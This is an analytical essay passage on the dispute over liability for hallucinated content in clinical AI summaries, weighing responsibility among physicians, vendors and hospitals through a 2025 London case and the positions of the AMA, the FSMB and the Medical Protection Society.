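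Blame can also push physicians away from AI. A physician who worries about colleagues' opinions might hide their use of the tool, rewrite good drafts to look like their own work, or reject a correct addition to show independence. One who expects to be legally responsible for every word may stop using the tool and write summaries from scratch, which is safer for patients only if the physician's own summaries are better. Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association is seeking legal protection for physicians who use AI as intended. Such protection would also change these incentives.

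No experiment has measured how legal liability affects the way clinicians edit AI summaries. Researchers could test this by telling some reviewers that they alone are responsible for the signed text and others that the vendor shares responsibility, then comparing how many planted errors and correct statements each group removes.

A physician who checks the record does not have to choose between avoiding blame and protecting the patient. If the physician opened the note, saw that the daughter had the allergy, and documented that reason when deleting the entry, the decision would be easy to defend if someone later questioned it. Keeping or deleting the allergy on a guess would be hard to defend, but the physician can only guess if the hospital leaves no time for checking.

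## The dispute over who should bear responsibility for hallucinated content

In the 2025 London case, an AI summary wrongly said that a healthy man had type 2 diabetes, and the reviewer noticed the error but filed the summary anyway. The vendor, the practice and the reviewer could each have prevented this. The dispute over responsibility for hallucinations is mostly about which of the three should pay or make changes when none of them prevents an error.

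### What each party could have done in London

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reported the case after *Fortune* reviewed the man's records. His general practice used Anima Health's tool, Annie, to process incoming documents. Besides the false diagnoses, the summary included symptoms he never had, doses for medicines he was not taking, and a street address and postcode for the fictitious hospital.

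The reviewer, who got distracted and saved the wrong version, was a medical summariser, whose job is to condense incoming documents for the record. Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking on behalf of the NHS, attributed the episode to human error and pointed out that a human has to review every document before the practice files it. Anima did not respond to Nolan's questions.

This was a clerical error rather than automation bias, because the summariser had already noticed the false content, which most reviewers in the experiments fail to do.

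Anima was best placed to prevent the false content itself. "Health Hospital" in "Health City" reads like sample text. Software could have caught such errors by looking up the address or checking that each diagnosis in the summary appeared in the source document. Either check would have protected every practice that used Annie. Without an explanation from the company, outsiders cannot tell where the text came from or whether the way the software saves drafts contributed to the slip.

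The practice could have reduced the consequences of a slip. Doctors diagnose diabetes from blood tests, so the practice could have refused to record a new diagnosis without a test result, or asked a second person to approve it. Either rule would have helped no matter how distracted the summariser was.

The summariser only had to save the other version. That precaution took the least effort but was also the least reliable, because busy people sometimes save the wrong file. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. "Human error" fairly describes the last step, but it doesn't explain why the draft was made up or why a single mistake could put diabetes in the man's record.

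### The case for holding the clinician responsible

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline US physicians. Its April 2024 policy, which Ashoo quotes, makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable "for any harms that occur". Ashoo thinks this made sense at the time, because physicians already answered for decisions based on diagnostic tests, guidelines and older software.

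A practical argument for holding the signing physician responsible is that an injured patient needs somebody identifiable to answer for the record, and the signer is easy to find. Patients may also want a responsible human. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* mentions polling in which more adults were open to medical uses of AI if a human did the final review.

Some vendors allocate responsibility similarly in their contracts. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026), the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, told an Irish consultation that AI providers sometimes limit or exclude their responsibility for how their systems perform, and that this was a significant issue in practice. HeartWise's license, which left final decisions to the Alabama clinic, had much the same purpose.

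Holding clinicians responsible for hallucinated content is fair only if they can detect the error, have the time and the source to check it, are free to refuse the tool, and know the patient.

The trial of children's emergency discharges found that clinicians detect some kinds of error well and others badly. Ashoo divides verification into three steps: confirming that a source contains the claim, that the AI interpreted it correctly, and that the overall conclusion follows. Ashoo calls the first step straightforward and doubts that anyone has time for the third. Checking an AI summary mostly involves the first step, so it should be easier than checking AI advice.

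The federation concedes in its policy that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex AI reached its answer. This is a weak excuse for missing an error in a summary, because a doctor does not need to understand GPT-4o to see that its summary contradicts a hospital letter. The number of statements to check is a better excuse, as is the lack of any source to open for a fact that the summary omits.

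Clinicians have little control over how much time they have to check a summary, since the hospital sets the caseload and a full check can take longer than writing the summary. They may also be unable to see the source information. According to Bettelheim, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, raises the possibility that an AI works from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis and that the physician may have no way to verify what it received.

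Doctors who are allowed to refuse AI drafts may have little practical choice. If a hospital schedules eight discharges in an afternoon on the assumption that AI will draft the summaries, the doctor cannot easily write all eight without it. KFF reports that California has passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI tools. The law should protect a doctor who disagrees with a draft, but it does not by itself give the doctor time to check the draft for errors.

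A rule written for physicians fits the London case badly. The physician who signs a discharge summary usually knows the patient, while the person summarising a practice's incoming letters usually does not and may not be a clinician.

All four conditions do hold for some statements. A ward doctor knows whether a patient takes a blood thinner and can open the medicines list in seconds, so it is fair to hold that doctor responsible for signing a summary that contains an invented warfarin prescription. Holding the doctor responsible is much harder to justify when the summary omits a finding that appears once in 300 notes, yet the federation's sentence covers both cases.

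The federation may refine its position. KFF reports that in early October 2026 it convened a workgroup to develop recommendations for state boards on clinical AI tools. In November it published the proceedings of a joint forum with the AMA that addressed liability (cfelixcpa, 2026, *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*).

### The case for holding the vendor responsible

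A vendor can fix a fault once for everybody. Suppose a tool drafts a million discharge summaries a year and sometimes invents allergies. Checking the allergies in each for 20 seconds would take physicians more than 5,500 hours a year, and they would still miss some errors. If the vendor's engineers spent 500 hours making the software copy allergies from the record's coded list, they would permanently remove most of the problem.

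The vendor can also spread the cost of injuries. If one summary in 100,000 leads to a $1 million injury, a vendor that produces a million summaries a year can expect ten such injuries and can cover them by adding $10 to the price of each summary. A physician who signs 2,000 summaries a year would see one such injury in 50 years. Physicians' insurance also spreads the cost, so the vendor's main advantage is that it might find a fixable pattern in ten claims a year, when a physician could learn very little from one claim in a career.

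The AMA adopted a policy on November 9, 2026, on who should be responsible for injuries caused by a faulty clinical AI product. It holds that responsibility should fall on the companies that make, sell or distribute the product instead of the physician, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA will also seek protection for physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

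An AMA liability framework from October targets contract terms that make someone else cover vendors' losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Liability gives a vendor little reason to improve its tool if a contract can pass that liability back to the hospital.

By Bettelheim's account, the AMA's policy would protect physicians who use a product "as intended", so the extent of the protection depends on what that phrase means. If a vendor states that it intends clinicians to verify every sentence of a draft against the record, hardly any physician would qualify, because hardly any does that. If "as intended" means only opening the draft, making some edits and signing it, the policy would protect physicians who checked nothing. Legislators would have to specify which checks a physician must make to qualify, and they could reasonably choose a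 short list of items where errors are dangerous, such as allergies and blood thinners.

The legal protection for physicians who reject AI output may leave some injured patients with nobody to claim from except the hospital. Suppose a physician deletes a true penicillin allergy from a summary because it looks like a hallucination, and the patient later has a severe reaction. The vendor has done nothing wrong because the summary was correct, and the law protects the physician. The problem would be smaller if the protection excluded careless rejections.

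Britain's main proposal is the Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), which asks the government to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability. This would close a gap in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines products mainly as tangible goods. The law firm Marks & Clerk notes that software has not qualified as a product under the act. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make product safety rules but does not settle who is liable when AI causes harm.

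Medical Protection argues that a clinician who rejects good AI output may face an allegation of negligence, while one who follows bad output risks becoming a "liability sink", the person who absorbs a claim for a fault they could not control. The organization has a financial interest in the dispute because it supports more than 300,000 members, many of them potential defendants. The AMA also represents people who would benefit from its policy, but neither organization's interest makes its arguments wrong.

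In Britain, Medical Protection wants the developer to be liable alongside the doctor, a more moderate proposal than that of the American Medical Association, which would move the claim away from the physician. Medical Protection applies its proposal to two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI system recommends too much warfarin, the GP increases the dose, and the patient bleeds. In the second, an AI system misses a lung cancer on an X-ray, and a radiologist, reassured by the AI's result, misses it too.

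A 2025 white paper that Medical Protection supported recommends that AI tools give clinicians information instead of recommendations, to reduce risk until the law changes. That would not help much with hallucinations in summaries. A summary that wrongly lists warfarin as a current medicine contains only information, but a GP who relies on it may still renew the prescription.

### Objections to vendor liability

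Vendors do not control how hospitals use their tools. The same software will make more mistakes if a hospital's notes are out of date, and more of those mistakes will reach patients if the hospital halves the time for review. In London, Anima could not have kept the summariser from getting distracted. This is a good argument against making vendors pay for every error, but it is less persuasive for content with no basis in the source, such as an invented hospital, because allowing too little time for review does not cause the software to invent things.

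Liability could also deter hospitals from adopting tools that are safer than the alternative. Suppose physicians' own summaries cause three $1 million injuries per 100,000 summaries, and reviewed AI drafts cause two. Suppose patients win compensation for only one in three of the injuries from physicians' summaries, which costs the hospital an average of $10 per summary. If the law made the vendor pay for both AI injuries, the vendor would have to charge an extra $20 per summary. Switching to the AI would save the hospital $10 in compensation and $7.50 of a physician's time, or only $17.50 per summary, so the hospital would keep using physicians' summaries even though they cause more injuries.

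Those numbers are invented, and Medical Protection's proposal would not make vendors pay for every injury, because the patient would still have to prove a defect. But the example shows the danger of holding AI to a much stricter standard than the physicians it assists.

Medical Protection expects reform to make doctors more willing to use AI because they would know who is liable. In its press statement, Roger McMillan, a healthcare lawyer at Carson McDowell, argues that defining AI as a product would also give developers clarity. Liability could also make vendors less willing to sell AI tools, and there is no good evidence yet on which effect would be larger.

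Medical Protection expects the EU's new product liability rules to apply in Northern Ireland from December 9, 2026, but not in the rest of the UK. Researchers could then look for effects of the rules by comparing how many AI tools vendors offer in each place and on what terms, though Northern Ireland is a small market and vendors may ignore the difference.

The third objection is that physicians who no longer expect to be held liable for a missed hallucination have less reason to look for one. This is plausible, although they would still care about their patients and could still lose their licenses. Existing liability has also not produced very careful review. Physicians in the experiments missed errors for reasons that a lawsuit would not change, such as not knowing that a statement was false.

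This objection is harder for the AMA to answer because, in June 2026, it adopted policies that treat physician oversight as essential wherever AI plays a part in patient care. The AMA can consistently call oversight essential and say it is unreasonable to expect physicians to catch hallucinations if oversight means deciding what to do for the patient while someone else guarantees that the summary is accurate. But it cannot then also argue that physicians' oversight protects patients from hallucinations.

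### The case for holding the deploying organization responsible

A hospital chooses the tool and which notes the tool receives, sets the number of discharges per doctor, and keeps much of the money that faster documentation saves. If it uses the time saved to assign doctors more patients instead of giving them time to check the summaries, it should bear the cost of the resulting errors.

The argument for shifting responsibility away from physicians is strongest when the hospital requires them to use the tool, because they can then no longer avoid the risk. Bettelheim reports that, under the AMA's policy, hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible for harmful errors when they require physicians to use a specific AI product.

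Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI performs. According to Bettelheim, hospitals argue that many systems are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard to identify. This argument is reasonable for a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, but poor for AI summaries. An auditor can compare a summary with the record without knowing anything about the model, and the hospital already holds the record.

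Hospitals can also detect patterns of error that individual clinicians cannot. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Cognizant, cites an external evaluation in which Epic's sepsis prediction model, which is not a language model, failed to identify 67% of patients with sepsis. A doctor who treats a few of these patients a month might attribute each miss to bad luck, but anyone who counts the misses across a hospital can see that the tool is failing.

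The EU's AI Act already gives organizations that deploy high-risk systems duties of this kind. According to Cognizant, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Many summary tools will probably fall outside the high-risk category, but a hospital could adopt the same duties voluntarily. It would then need to give reviewers more power than they have if they can edit a sentence but cannot slow the queue or switch off a bad tool.

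A general practice with a handful of doctors has no audit department, may sign whatever contract the vendor offers, and could not pay a large claim without insurance. Placing the same burden on it as on a hospital chain that deploys the same tool would mostly penalize it for being small.

### Sharing responsibility

Martin Hilbert, who studies the social role of algorithms at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that the responsible party varies from case to case. The American Medical Association's (AMA) October governance framework assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). The AMA wrote the voluntary framework for agentic AI that performs clinical functions, which can include documentation.

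In the London case, the criteria apply to all three parties. Anima controlled the model. The practice had authority over how documents entered the record. The summariser had the most specific knowledge, having seen that this draft was false. A scheme based on these criteria would therefore have to divide the cost among them, and the division would affect how they behave.

Fixed shares of liability work badly because they can leave a party with no financial reason to prevent injuries. Suppose a vendor could spend $300,000 on a repair that would prevent injuries costing $500,000. If it always pays half of any claim, the repair saves it only $250,000, so it has no financial reason to make it. If it pays the full cost of injuries that a reasonable repair would have prevented, the repair saves it $500,000. The same reasoning applies to a hospital that could hire more staff. Each party's share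 should therefore depend on what it failed to do, which is fairer but requires an investigation.

The patient should not have to wait for an investigation into who was responsible. The vendor or hospital could compensate the patient first and then dispute how much each owes, much as the new EU rules allow. Medical Protection also says that reform should not delay compensation. An investigation would need the original draft, the signed version and a record of who changed what, so a scheme for sharing liability works only if someone keeps these records.

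### Where the parties really differ

The organizations in this debate often use "responsible" for different things.

| Organization | Position | Kind of responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federation of State Medical Boards | Physicians answer for harm from their use of AI | Mainly professional discipline |
| AMA | Vendors pay for defective products, and organizations pay when they require a product that causes harm | Compensation |
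| Medical Protection | AI developers are strictly liable for defects, alongside negligent clinicians | Compensation |
| Hospitals | Developers and vendors monitor performance | Monitoring |
| AdvaMed | The FDA keeps its current approach to generative AI devices | Regulation |

Some of these positions are compatible. A state could protect physicians from paying damages for a vendor's defect while its medical board still disciplined a physician who signed summaries without reading them. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, is addressing the FDA, and many summary tools are not devices. According to Bettelheim, AdvaMed opposes post-sale monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. That position does not address who compensates a patient.

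One disagreement is about whether review works. The federation's position and Noble's statement for the NHS both treat the human reviewer as a safeguard. Blaming a reviewer who missed a dangerous hallucination would be reasonable if reviewers caught nearly all of them. But if reviewers given adequate time still miss a third, the misses are a predictable property of the system, and whoever designed or bought it should be held responsible. Audits could settle much of this disagreement, and the answer will probably differ between an invented allergy and an omitted test result.

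The parties also disagree about who can measure the error rate. If one summary in 1,000 contains a serious hallucination, a physician who signs 2,000 a year will encounter about two and may notice neither. A hospital with 50,000 summaries a year will have about 50, and a vendor with a million will have about 1,000. But the vendor may not have access to the records that would reveal them, and the hospital may never check for them. Hospitals want vendors to monitor for errors, and AdvaMed resists monitoring that it considers out of proportion to the risk. If both sides prevail, physicians could remain liable for errors whose frequency nobody has measured. Requiring hospitals to report confirmed hallucinations to vendors, and vendors to publish the totals, would be a modest way to avoid this.

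Finally, they differ over whether clinicians use these tools by choice. The federation's policy makes most sense for a physician who picked the tool and can stop using it, while the AMA is most concerned with physicians whose employers require it. Many clinicians will be somewhere in between, allowed to ignore the draft but given a schedule that assumes they will use it. A court or legislature could test whether use is voluntary by asking what happens when a doctor writes summaries without the tool for a month. Use is voluntary if the hospital gives that doctor fewer discharges, but compulsory in practice if the doctor has to stay until nine every evening to finish. In the second case, the hospital should bear more of the responsibility.
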